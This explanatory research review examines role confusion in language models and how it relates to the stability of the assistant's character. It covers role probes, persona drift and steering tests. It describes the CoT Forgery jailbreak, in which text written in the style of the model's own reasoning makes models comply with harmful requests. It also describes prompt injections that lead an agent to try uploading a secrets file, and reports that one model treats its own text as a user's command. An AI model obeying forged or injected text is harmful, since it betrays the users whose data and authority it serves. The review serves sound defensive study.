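# Role Confusion and the Stability of a Language Model's Assistant Character

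## Roles, personas and the question of a common weakness

Large language models predict how a text will continue. In chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, a person writes a message and the model continues the text as an assistant. For this to work, the model has to keep track of who wrote what, so that it does not treat a sentence on a web page as an order from the user. It also has to keep answering as the same character, the helpful assistant its developer trained, whatever the conversation turns to.

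Language models can mistake who wrote a piece of text, and they can also lose their assistant character. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses the term role confusion for the first failure, in which the model internally treats text as coming from somewhere other than its labeled source. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. They plant text in a low-authority place, such as a web page, and the model gives it the authority of the user or of its own reasoning. Persona drift is movement away from the assistant character during a conversation, with or without an attacker. Displacement is the replacement of that character by another persona because someone arranged the context to cause it.

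Role confusion and failures of character may have a common cause inside the model. If so, a more reliable way of marking who wrote what would also make the assistant's character more stable. Otherwise, developers need a separate remedy for each.

### One stream of tokens

Suppose a city library runs a chat assistant with a standing instruction to give brief answers to questions about its branches. A reader asks whether the Elm Street branch opens on Sundays. The model writes in its reasoning that it should look up the hours, then calls a search tool. The tool returns the branch's web page, and the model replies that the branch opens at noon. The reader sees only the question and the answer.

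The model receives one long string instead of that layout. Markers called role tags separate the parts of the string. One tag marks the library's instruction as system text, another opens the user's turn, and others set off the reasoning, the web page and the reply. Software splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. OpenAI publishes a small software library, Harmony, that does this conversion for its gpt-oss models. It takes a list of messages, each with a role, and returns a single list of tokens for the model to continue as the assistant.

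Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) emphasize in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that, apart from its trained weights, the model has only the text of the conversation to work from. If someone changed "noon" to "ten" in the library assistant's earlier reply, the model would base its next reply on "ten". The provider's software inserts the role tags and normally breaks up any tag a user types, which prevents outsiders from inserting real ones. An outsider can still imitate the usual style of text under a given tag, and in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, style often influenced the model more than the tag did.

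A role tag is meant primarily to signal a message's source and authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, defines a role as the source of a message and ranks the sources. It splits the system role in two, ranking OpenAI's own messages above the developer's (here the library's) and both above the user's. Tool output and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default. If the branch's web page contained an instruction to recommend a certain café, the assistant should treat it as a fact about the page.

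Even without an attacker, the labels identify the source of text less reliably than this ranking suggests. Developers may send OpenAI's models "assistant" messages that no model wrote. Text in the assistant's turn that the model did not write is called prefill. The user role also serves as a catch-all for data.

Ye and colleagues observe that roles now convey identity as well as trust, because what the assistant has written so far sets the persona in which it continues. Its earlier replies carry no authority as instructions, but they are the clearest evidence in the context of which persona the model has been using. A library assistant whose last ten replies were curt and sarcastic is therefore likely to continue in that tone.

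### Activations, probes and steering

Researchers study how a model interprets a piece of text by examining its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Each layer computes an update from the vector it receives and adds it to that vector, and the running sum across layers is called the residual stream. Layers also use information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the word "noon" can reflect the tag before it, the web page and the tone of the reader's question.

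Many properties of text seem to correspond to directions in this space. If *h* is a token's activation vector and *v* is a vector of length one, the dot product *v · h* measures how far the token lies along *v*. A linear probe learns such directions from labelled examples. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* for each possible label, then converts the sums into probabilities. In a role probe the labels are roles, so it gives the probability that the model represents a token as user text, as its own reasoning, and so on.

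A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers steer the model by replacing an activation *h* with *h + αv*, where *v* is a direction and *α* sets the strength of the push, and watching how the model's writing changes. The results can be ambiguous because two directions that are not at right angles overlap, so a push along one also shifts the activations along the other. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, corrected for this overlap when they measured how far steering moved a model between its assistant and other personas. They used randomly chosen directions to estimate how much movement the overlap alone would produce, and subtracted it. Any claim that role and character share a direction needs a similar control.

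### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces the assistant to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Much of that text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires modeling those people to some degree. For example, if a story has Linda asking David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, tracking what each of them knows and intends helps the model continue it. The model thus learns to simulate many personas. In post-training, developers have the model complete the assistant's side of many dialogues and reinforce the replies they prefer, which selects one of these personas and refines it.

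The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats the assistant as a probability distribution over characters. Each training example raises the weight of characters who would have given that reply and lowers the weight of the rest. What training leaves behind is still a distribution, and the conversation goes on updating it. In symbols, if *p(c)* is the weight on character *c* after training, then a context *x* changes it to

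*p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)*.

The assistant therefore need not be one coherent persona in every context. Enough evidence for another character can outweigh the training. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot attacks this way. These attacks fill a prompt with example exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves.

Much of the evidence for the persona account comes from unexpected results in fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people, which the training data never mentioned. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This is what one would expect if training shifts the model's estimate of the character it is playing, since secretly adding security holes to someone's program suggests malice and adding them on request usually doesn't.

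Marks and colleagues acknowledge that how much of a model's behaviour the persona selection model explains is an open question. However, they have an answer to most apparent counterexamples. When a string of near-gibberish makes a model comply with a harmful request, they say the model is performing its character badly and don't count the case against the theory. This makes the theory hard to refute by example, and it is safer to use it as a vocabulary for describing behaviour than to treat it as an established mechanism.

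Measurements inside models give the vocabulary some support. Danilov and colleagues had Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, reply as itself, reply as one of four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or write a story. They then broke the residual stream down into "features", learned directions of which only a few are active at once, and steered the model with each one to see its effect. Features that produce the assistant's habits, such as offering help or validating the user's feelings, were active on average in about 82% of the ordinary replies and 57% of the roleplay. In the stories the figure never exceeded 2.2%. So when the model played a persona, it was still to a fair extent the assistant with something added, whereas the characters in its stories were not. A check on Llama-3.1-8B supported this finding, and work on larger models has found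 a single direction, which Anthropic calls the Assistant Axis, that separates the default assistant from other personas.

### Two questions that are easy to merge

Whether a piece of text is in the assistant's turn is a question about its source, separate from the question of what character the assistant is. Ordinary usage blurs this distinction, and so does some official usage. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, treats "model" and "assistant" as near synonyms.

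In the Gemma experiment, the source of the text stays the same and only the character varies. Whether it plays a dog, a robot or a narrator, the model always writes after the marker that opens its own turn. The experiment doesn't show how Gemma represents the turn itself, because Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally active in every setting. Those would have included any feature that meant only "this is the assistant's turn".

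In one case from actual use, the assistant's character changed during an ongoing conversation. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an always-on agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, that had begun to refer to Paul as somebody else. This happened because the software around the model supplied the instruction describing Paul only when a session began and left it out on every later turn, though the full conversation history remained. In a controlled version, with scheduled automatic check-ins before a human message, 37 of 40 sessions without the instruction went wrong in some way, compared with none of the 20 in which the software supplied it every time.

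Those failures do not cleanly separate errors about source from errors about character. Some of the agents treated the human's message as part of a conversation between other parties, which looks like a mistake about who was addressing whom. A variant in which the human did not use the name Paul gives clearer evidence. All ten agents without the instruction answered normally, and when asked directly who was speaking, all ten identified themselves as Claude. Fraile Navarro describes Paul in such cases as represented but no longer enacted, meaning that the information about him was still in the history but the agents now used "I" for another identity. The experiment covered only one model and examined its outputs, not its activations. The agents also moved towards the default assistant, whereas developers worry most about drift away from it.

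A model can also confuse roles without changing persona. If the library assistant mistook a planted command on the web page for the reader's request, it could carry out the command as the same courteous, helpful character. The character can also influence text outside the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished *user* message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. The model completed the message with the outcome that led to its preferred task 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the harmful task 1% of the time, while the underlying pretrained model typically chose the two about equally often.

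The questions also differ in kind. The question of a text's source has a right answer, which the software records in a tag, but there is no such tag for character. A system prompt can describe the character and training can favour it, but beyond that the model has only the conversation to go on. If someone spends an hour telling the library assistant about a bereavement, the assistant may end up as a different character even though the user has forged nothing.

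### Three accounts

On account A, the model uses one representation for both questions, so whatever corrupts it breaks both. The history of roles makes this somewhat plausible. Before tags existed, people got useful answers from GPT-3 by typing speaker labels into the prompt, and the label "Assistant" both marked whose turn it was and named a character. Ye and colleagues suggest, based on very little testing so far, that the excited tone of a shop's web page could make the model more enthusiastic even when the page is inside a tool tag. The Gemma results also give a faint hint that reading the user's turn and calling up the assistant are connected. Steering certain early-layer features brings in the assistant to comment on a roleplay already under way, but only when the steering covers part of a later user turn.

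In Account B, the common weakness lies in the evidence the model uses. The model represents who is writing separately from who it is, but it infers both from wording, style and other cues that anyone who can add text to the context can forge. This is consistent with the persona selection model, in which the context updates the character, although that theory does not cover how language models identify roles.

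On account C, the failures are separate and only sometimes occur together. One can contribute to the other, for example when a forged reply passes for the assistant's own and so becomes part of the record from which the model infers its character. Otherwise, a model could be vulnerable to prompt injection but steady in character, or the reverse.

The accounts predict different results for the same tests.

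| Test | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the model's representation of role, leaving the text unchanged | Character shifts too | Character stays put | Character stays put, unless the steering makes foreign text count as the assistant's own |
| Reword a text so that it sounds like another source, keeping its meaning | Role and character shift together | Both tend to shift, each to its own degree | Role may shift; character shifts only if the text now counts as the assistant's own |
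| Hold an emotional conversation in which tags and style agree | Character drifts only if the representation of role moves as well | Character can drift alone | Character can drift alone |
| Give every token a role signal that nobody can forge and that the model relies on | Both failures become rarer | Role confusion becomes rarer; cues about character keep their force | Role confusion becomes rarer; character improves only where forged replies were the cause |

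Accounts B and C are the hardest pair to tell apart. Everything in a conversation reaches a chat model as text, so B would be trivially true if it meant only that both answers depend on wording. To be a substantive claim, B must predict that the *same* features of wording change both answers across many inputs, including inputs where no foreign text is mistaken for the assistant's. The difficulty with account A is that two representations can overlap partially, and the amount of overlap can change from layer to layer. Among the features that Danilov and colleagues retained, the number shared by the assistant and all four personas fell from 24 at an early layer to 9 at a late one. If the overlap between role and character changes in a similar way, a test at one layer could favour A and the same test at a later layer could favour B.

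## Role probes: how a model judges who is speaking

Choosing between these accounts requires measuring which role a model assigns to a piece of text, regardless of its tag. The model's behaviour alone is not enough to determine this. If the library assistant obeys a command planted in a web page, it may have represented the command as the reader's, or it may have correctly represented it as tool output and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues built role probes to distinguish these cases by reading the model's activations.

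### Training on text with no natural role

In real conversations, the writing changes along with the role tag. Users ask questions, tools return tables and code, and reasoning consists of notes about what to do next. A role probe trained on real conversations, with each token labeled by its tag, could therefore score well just by detecting questions. A high Userness score could then mean either that the text is in the user's turn or that it is a question.

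Ye and colleagues therefore used text that belongs to no role. They drew 250 passages from web collections of the kind used for pretraining and wrapped each passage in each of the five tags in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. An advertisement for a barbecue class, for example, appears once as a system instruction, once as a user's message, and so on. Because the words are identical in all five copies, only the tag can make the activations at "barbecue" differ. They never gave the probe the activations of the tag's own tokens, so it had to learn how a tag affects the text after it.

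Many models' chat formats place reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so the final answer always follows a block of reasoning and sits later in the sequence. A probe could use either pattern as a shortcut for identifying the role. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues filled the reasoning block with random text of varying length and put matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles.

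The probe is a multinomial logistic regression, which they fitted separately at each layer. For a token with activation vector *h*, the probability of role *r* is

*P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)*,

where the sum runs over all roles *s*, and training chooses the weight vectors *w* and the offsets *b*. CoTness is this probability for the reasoning role (CoT stands for "chain of thought"), and Userness, Systemness, Assistantness and Toolness are the probabilities for the others. The odds between two roles depend only on how far *h* lies along the difference between their weight vectors. Training on neutral text aligns that difference with the effect of the tags, but anything else that pushes *h* the same way will also raise the score.

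Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web text held back from training and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations. They report that user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tried, but reasoning was easy to separate in fewer of them. Most of the detailed results come from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which separates all the roles unusually well.

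### One conversation under three sets of tags

In the main demonstration, a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. Ye and colleagues ran the conversation through the model with its correct tags, then with no tags, and then with everything inside user tags, without changing the words.

With correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's text averaged 3% and the assistant's replies 5%. A probe trained on web text thus works on real dialogue. Without tags, the reasoning still averaged 83%, though the probe had learned only the effect of tags and should have scored it much lower. Inside user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness, and the assistant's replies averaged 92% Assistantness.

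A simplified explanation is that the tag adds one vector to a token's activation and the style of the text adds another. In the training passages the style is the same under every tag, so the probe learns the direction of the tag's vector. In the tomato conversation, the style vector points largely in the same direction as the vector for the tag that matches that style, and is longer. When a line of reasoning is placed under the user tag, its style therefore moves the activation further towards "reasoning" than the tag moves it towards "user".

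Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate representations for "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning". A footnote limits this claim to sameness "up to overlapping linear projections", which matters because the probe measures only the directions it learned from neutral text. When tag and style disagree, a user tag might still leave a trace in some other direction, which this probe would miss. A probe trained on conversations with deliberately mismatched tags and styles could test for such a trace. The experiment shows that style affects the same directions as tags and has the stronger effect there. The paper's broader claim, that the model's internal space has no boundary between roles, goes beyond this evidence.

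### Four models

To see whether the result held more widely, Ye and colleagues tested four models on 200 real conversations. They kept the messages people had written but had each model write its own replies, so that the assistant text would be in its usual style. They then put whole conversations inside tool tags, which reproduces the conflict between style and tag in a typical prompt injection.

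| Model | Userness of user text in user tags | Userness of user text in tool tags | Assistantness of assistant text in assistant tags | Assistantness of assistant text in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

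User text inside tool tags kept 76–88% Userness, and its Toolness never reached 20%. If tags governed the representation, its Userness would be close to zero.

Style outweighed the tags in both models, but the tags did have some effect, which is easier to see in odds than in percentages near 100. The effect was clear in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, where the fall from 99.7% to 87.6% means that the odds in favour of "user" dropped from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. In gpt-oss-120b, the odds barely moved, from about 7.5 to 1 to 5.8 to 1.

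The choice of layer also does not change the conclusion, at least for role. From the early layers onwards, scores for the mistagged text stayed close to those for the correctly tagged text, and the tag did not regain its influence in any later layer.

### Forged reasoning

To test whether these representations affect behaviour, Ye and colleagues designed an attack called CoT Forgery, which they expected to work only if a model mistook the source of text. The attacker writes a passage that imitates the target model's reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is allowed, then places it in a user message or a web page.

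Reasoning is useful to imitate because a model normally acts on conclusions it has already reached. The library assistant can question a reader's claim that its policy permits something, but it treats the same claim as settled if it represents it as its own earlier reasoning.

Ye and colleagues tried the attack on six OpenAI models with the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models refuse. Without the forged passage, the models complied with 0–4% of the requests. With it, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three sizes of GPT-5 complied with 17–52%. The attack also worked on models from other developers, with success rates of 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

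In another experiment, an agent with command-line access was asked to summarize a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. With the instruction alone, the agent tried to upload the file in 0–2% of trials, except with gpt-oss-20b, where it tried in 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% across the models. These rates include failed uploads.

The plausibility of the arguments seems to have made little difference. When Ye and colleagues replaced plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt, the average success rate was 60%, compared with 63% for the plausible versions. Wording mattered far more. When they had a language model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style of the target's reasoning, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

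They also removed elements of the style one at a time. Normalizing only the sentence structure lowered CoTness from 79% to 42% and success from 61% to 26%. Replacing one common two-word phrase lowered success to 42%, while changing the pronouns had little effect. The paper reports these figures for gpt-oss-20b, but that model's success rate exceeded 80% in the main test. The starting rate of 61% instead matches the average for all six models, so the ranking of the elements is more reliable than the exact rates.

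Role confusion explains both results well, since a model that took the passage for its own reasoning would have little reason to check the argument. But the rewriting could also have removed something else that mattered. OpenAI trained several of these models to reason about its safety policies before answering, which they do in a distinctive style. A statement in that style that the policy permits a request might trigger compliance directly, whatever source the model attributes it to. Success rates alone can't distinguish the two explanations, so the activations are needed as well.

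### Role scores and the success of attacks

In gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages averaged 79% CoTness even though they were inside user tags, while the model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the forgeries scored higher because they contain the typical markers of the style more densely than genuine reasoning does. After rewriting, the same passages averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness, so the model now represented them mostly as user text.

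The CoTness of a forgery also starts low and rises through the passage until it matches or exceeds that of the real reasoning. Ye and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that many-shot attacks might rely on a similar gradual rise over a much longer text.

They then sorted 626 attempts, one styled and one rewritten without the style for each of the 313 requests, by the CoTness of the forged passage. Success rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. Much of this apparent dose-response curve could reflect the difference between the styled and rewritten attempts, which already differed greatly in both CoTness and success.

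The experiment on ordinary prompt injection largely avoids this problem. Users have no single style that an attacker could add or remove, so Ye and colleagues kept one command to upload a secrets file and varied only the words around it. Some of the 212 framings stated in plain language who had written the command, some imitated the formatting of other chat systems, and some gave no hint of a source. The Userness score covered only the command's tokens, which were identical every time.

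Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of all framings but all of the top 5% ranked by Userness. Claiming that a user wrote the text was enough to move the command's representation towards the one that real user tags produce.

Over 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success when Ye and colleagues controlled for the role each framing claimed, using a logistic regression (coefficient 6.01, standard error 1.30). Among framings that claimed the same role, an increase of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (*e*^0.601).

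A probe can thus predict from the input, before the model responds, which attacks are likely to succeed. This does not show that the perceived role causes the compliance, because a framing could raise Userness and obedience independently. Whether the link is causal is disputed, and settling the question requires intervening on the activations.

Role confusion also occurs without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something in its own turn that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real instruction. This is a serious error for an agent because users authorize consequential actions in their turns, so the agent could in effect give itself permission to take those actions.

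### Role perception, memorization and newer models

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist a prompt injection. With role perception, the model recognizes that a command is in tool output, which has no authority, and ignores it however it is phrased. With attack memorization, the model recognizes the command as a kind of attack it met in training, so this defense fails against new forms of attack. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models of late 2025 relied on memorization, which would explain why those models scored almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks while human testers who kept adapting their attacks got past their defenses nearly every time.

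These two ways do not cover every case. An agent might refuse to upload a secrets file because doing so has nothing to do with summarizing a web page. It would need only a sense of what the task requires, not a correct view of the source or a memory of similar attacks. Relying on that sense has a drawback that Ye and colleagues also see in memorization. A model wary of uploads in general will hesitate over legitimate ones and start to substitute its own judgment for the user's authority.

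The success rates for forged reasoning are specific to when they were measured. Ye and colleagues developed the attack in late 2025 for a contest OpenAI held to find flaws in its models. In June 2026 they reported that leading closed models could mostly resist it. The models apparently do this by discounting reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, rather than by identifying roles correctly.

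If so, the newer defence still depends on style. A closer imitation of the model's reasoning might get past it, and a model that judges reasoning by its style may come to discount its own. Ye and colleagues warn that the model would then no longer reliably act on its conclusions, which would make its reasoning less useful to people who read it to understand what the model does.

Other kinds of prompt injection remain a problem, though resistance has improved. Ye and colleagues cite tests from May 2026 in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4. They expect determined human attackers to succeed more often.

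System cards, in which companies publish test results for new models, also show how much persistence helps attackers. According to VentureBeat's report on a card that Anthropic released in February 2026, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through the chat but did worse against those that came through tools and outside content. Both companies have released newer models since.

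None of these figures shows why a model resisted. A lower rate could come from better role perception, training on more attacks, or filters outside the model. A role probe could help separate these explanations, but it needs access to the model's activations, which the makers of closed models do not give the public. The four models that Ye and colleagues probed have open weights and are of moderate size, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters.

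### Position and the system prompt

Position is the misleading cue for system text. Earlier studies had found that models follow a system prompt less reliably as it gets longer, and that moving an instruction from the system role to the user role often changes nothing. Ye and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Systemness scores of gpt-oss-20b. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at the hundredth token.

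The untagged text at the very beginning scored close to 100% on Systemness, and the scores declined almost steadily from there. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the text just before it. If the tag governed the representation, Systemness would have jumped at that point. Even with the prompt in its usual place at the start, Systemness fell quickly from one token to the next.

The probe could not have learned this from its own training data, where position was unrelated to role. The model itself must have learned it, presumably because system prompts nearly always come first in training, which makes position a convenient shortcut for identifying them.

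Systemness also helped predict the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues gave the model 160 pairs of conflicting instructions, one in the system prompt and one from the user, and used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict when it would follow the user's instruction. The prediction had an AUC of 0.74, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen case where the model followed the user above one where the model followed the system prompt 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and predicting from the number of tokens gave 59%.

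This matters for character because developers often describe the character they want in the system prompt. The library might ask its assistant to be warm and never sarcastic. If the finding holds for other models, they would give a trait near the end of a long prompt less system authority than one in the first line. They might give very little to a reminder inserted halfway through a conversation, even with the correct tag.

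A system prompt at the start of a conversation keeps the same Systemness as the conversation grows, because these models compute a token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. Gradual drift must have some other cause, such as the growing amount of conversation that competes with the prompt. A description with little authority may still work as evidence about the assistant's character. Under the persona selection model, a sentence about a warm librarian makes that persona more likely whether or not the model treats the sentence as an instruction.

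The experiment measured which instruction the model obeyed and did not examine its character. Ye and colleagues caution that training on system prompts varies greatly between models, and they leave open whether other models show the same effect.

### From role to character

Ye and colleagues discuss character only briefly. In a section they added after the conference version of the paper, they remark that past assistant text sets the future persona. They offer this as an observation about how people use roles and did not test it.

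Together with the results on the four models, however, the remark suggests how role confusion could damage character. Assistant text kept 85–98% Assistantness inside tool tags. A rude chatbot's transcript on a web page could therefore register as the library assistant's own replies and make the assistant rude. Account C allows this link between the two failures. The probes support the first step, that foreign text can register as assistant text, but these experiments do not show that the persona then changes.

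Assistantness is also an ambiguous measure. The assistant text in these tests came from models answering in their usual way, so it had the assistant character's voice as well as coming from the assistant's turn. A high score inside tool tags could mean that the model represents the text as its own output, but it could also partly reflect that the text sounds like the default character.

One could test these accounts by having a model reply in its own turn as a sarcastic librarian, with all the tags correct, and measuring Assistantness. If the score stayed high while the character changed, that would be evidence against account A, in which the model uses one representation for both role and character. If the score fell, either account could still be right, because in account B the model also uses style to infer the role.

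Ye and colleagues also conjecture that a web page's excited tone could "bleed" into the model's persona, which might make the model more inclined to recommend a purchase. They reason that if a model perceives roles in degrees, the effects of roles probably vary by degree too. Each piece of outside text could then shift the model's state slightly, including in ways that the text's tag should prevent.

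The paper's appendix presents the idea as speculative and not empirically validated. The only evidence in the write-up is a footnote on informal early tests by Ye and colleagues. In these tests, text about cockroaches on food product pages did not make shopping agents buy less, but other text could make them more trusting or more sceptical.

Purchases are a poor measure of persona, because a confident product page might lead a model to rate the product more highly without changing the model's character. A better test would present the same facts in tool output, once in an excited tone and once in a neutral one, and then ask the model about something unrelated. If the excited version changed the tone of that answer, or moved the activations along a direction known to track persona, that would show that the tone of tool output can carry over into the model's persona.

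The page's Toolness would then help explain the effect. If the persona shifted only when Toolness was low, role confusion would be the likely cause. If it shifted even when the model clearly represented the page as tool output, tone would be affecting the character without any mistake about who was speaking.

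## Does perceived role cause compliance? A replication and a steering test

Userness predicted which injected commands gpt-oss-20b would obey, but it might not have contributed to the obedience. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), compares the probe in that case to a thermometer, which shows that a patient has a fever, though cooling the thermometer doesn't cure the patient.

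The answer also matters for character because Account A predicts that changing the model's representation of role will change its character. Testing this requires changing the representation without changing the text, but the direction a probe has learned may be the wrong one to steer along.

### Predictive and causal directions

Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, which varied independently, and that user text scored one unit higher than tool text on each. Within each role, the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The first is the more reliable guide, so a good probe relies mainly on it. For normally distributed classes with the same spread, the best weights are

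*w ∝ Σ⁻¹ Δμ*,

where *Δμ* is the difference between the two class averages and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which describes the variation within each class. In the example, *w* is (1, 1/9). If researchers steer along *w* until the probe's score has moved all the way from the tool average to the user average, the second coordinate moves only about 12% of the way. If later layers act on the second coordinate, the probe reading will change completely and the behaviour hardly at all.

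This gap appears in real models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions ranging from a version of *w* to the plain difference *Δμ*, holding constant how much each one disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to *Δμ* than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The paper did not test roles.

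In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to roles, conflicts between system and user instructions in Llama-3.1-8B. Of the directions they tried for steering, the one that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%. An average of four logistic-regression probes, each trained on a different conflict, raised it to 53.0%. Probes can therefore supply a direction that works for steering, but a probe's accuracy does not show whether its direction will work.

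### Mogford's replication

Mogford rebuilt the experiments of Ye and colleagues on a single consumer graphics card, using gpt-oss-20b. The main effects reappeared in the same direction, though their sizes are not directly comparable. The largest figure for the effect of style, about 87%, came from layer 8. At layer 12, which the original paper used, the figure was about 67%.

For the causal test, Mogford paired each of 16 harmful questions with a forged passage in the style of the model's reasoning and with a plain rewording of that passage. The styled versions succeeded on 12 questions (75%) and the reworded ones on 4 (25%). Mogford then steered the model along the probe's reasoning direction. The success rates were still 75% and 25% even when steering had brought both versions to a CoTness of about 93%.

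Mogford initially concluded from this flat result that CoTness only accompanies the real cause of compliance, but withdrew the conclusion after running a positive control. The control steered along a direction built to change compliance, the difference between the activations of successful and refused attacks. Pushing reworded attacks far towards "comply" changed their success rate from 25% to 19%, and pushing styled attacks towards "refuse" changed theirs from 75% to 62%. With 16 questions, those are changes of one question and two. Since the method could not change compliance even along this direction, the flat result could not show whether CoTness causes compliance.

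Mogford then used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. Patching the reworded passage's activations into the styled run at three layers cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford also amplified the part of the difference between the two runs' activations that lay in the probe's four-dimensional role subspace. The effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of an equally large change in a random four-dimensional subspace (*p* = 0.6).

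The patching result is ambiguous because a forgery succeeds only when many conditions hold, so almost any disruption to the activations can restore the refusal. Patching in the other direction, from compliant runs into refusing ones, would be more informative because random disruption is unlikely to turn a refusal into compliance. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Readable Before Actionable*, using Qwen-2.5-7B on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. Patching activations from hijacked runs into runs that had resisted the attack made the model carry it out 65.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a random direction. Patching can therefore have a specific effect, but a whole activation vector carries far more than role, so this result does not show that role is the cause.

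The positive control may have failed because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found that chain-of-thought reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. The effect of steering the model while it reads the prompt may fade, or the model may reason its way back to a refusal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a similar problem. A probe could easily read an agent's preferred action from its activations, but steering did not reliably change the action, and the researchers knew of no direction that would have served as a positive control.

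### Two clues against causation

Mogford thinks two further findings, neither of which depends on a working intervention, suggest that CoTness accompanies compliance without causing it. About 95% of the difference between styled and reworded passages lies outside the probe's role directions. When style is held fixed, CoTness largely stops predicting which attacks succeed.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Rewording a passage changes its vocabulary, rhythm and sentence length, and the activations reflect these changes whether or not they affect compliance. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random four-dimensional subspace would typically contain well under 1% of the squared length of any difference between activations. If Mogford's figure measures squared length, the remaining 5% is a large share for so few dimensions. A small component can also have a large effect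 if later layers are sensitive to it.

The loss of prediction within each style is harder to dismiss, but the relationship could still be real. Charles Ye, replying to Mogford under the name charlescye, suggests that it shows up only when CoTness varies a great deal, and that holding style fixed removes most of that variation. Similarly, height predicts success at basketball in the general population but much less among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall. Distinguishing these explanations would require many forgeries in the same style with widely different CoTness. Ye also concedes that confounds are difficult to rule out for forged reasoning, because rewording it changes many things at once.

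### The stated role as an instrument

Ye's main reply concerns ordinary prompt injection. He agrees that probe directions are downstream measurements of the model's representation of role, not the vector that drives it. His team's early steering results looked good but turned out not to be robust. But he says the paper's claim is that role confusion causes compliance, and that the probe only measures role confusion. To support this claim without a causal vector, he uses instrumental variables, a method from economics.

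The method relies on something that researchers can vary and that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. To find out whether a training course helps people get jobs, for example, they might invite a random half of a group of job seekers. If *Z* is the invitation, *X* is attendance and *Y* is getting a job, the effect of the course on the people whom the invitation persuades to attend is

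*[E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0)] / [E(X | Z = 1) − E(X | Z = 0)]*,

the gain in jobs divided by the gain in attendance. This works only if the invitation cannot help people find jobs in any other way.

In the prompt injection experiment, the command stayed fixed while the framing around it varied, and Userness and attack success rose together. Compliance comes after Userness is measured, so it cannot have caused the Userness, but a hidden factor could have caused both. Ye argues that such a factor would have to vary with genuine role tags when the content is constant, because that is what the probe learned to detect. False declarations of role would also have to be able to produce it, and it would have to influence compliance. He concludes that any realistic factor meeting these conditions is role identity or a component of it.

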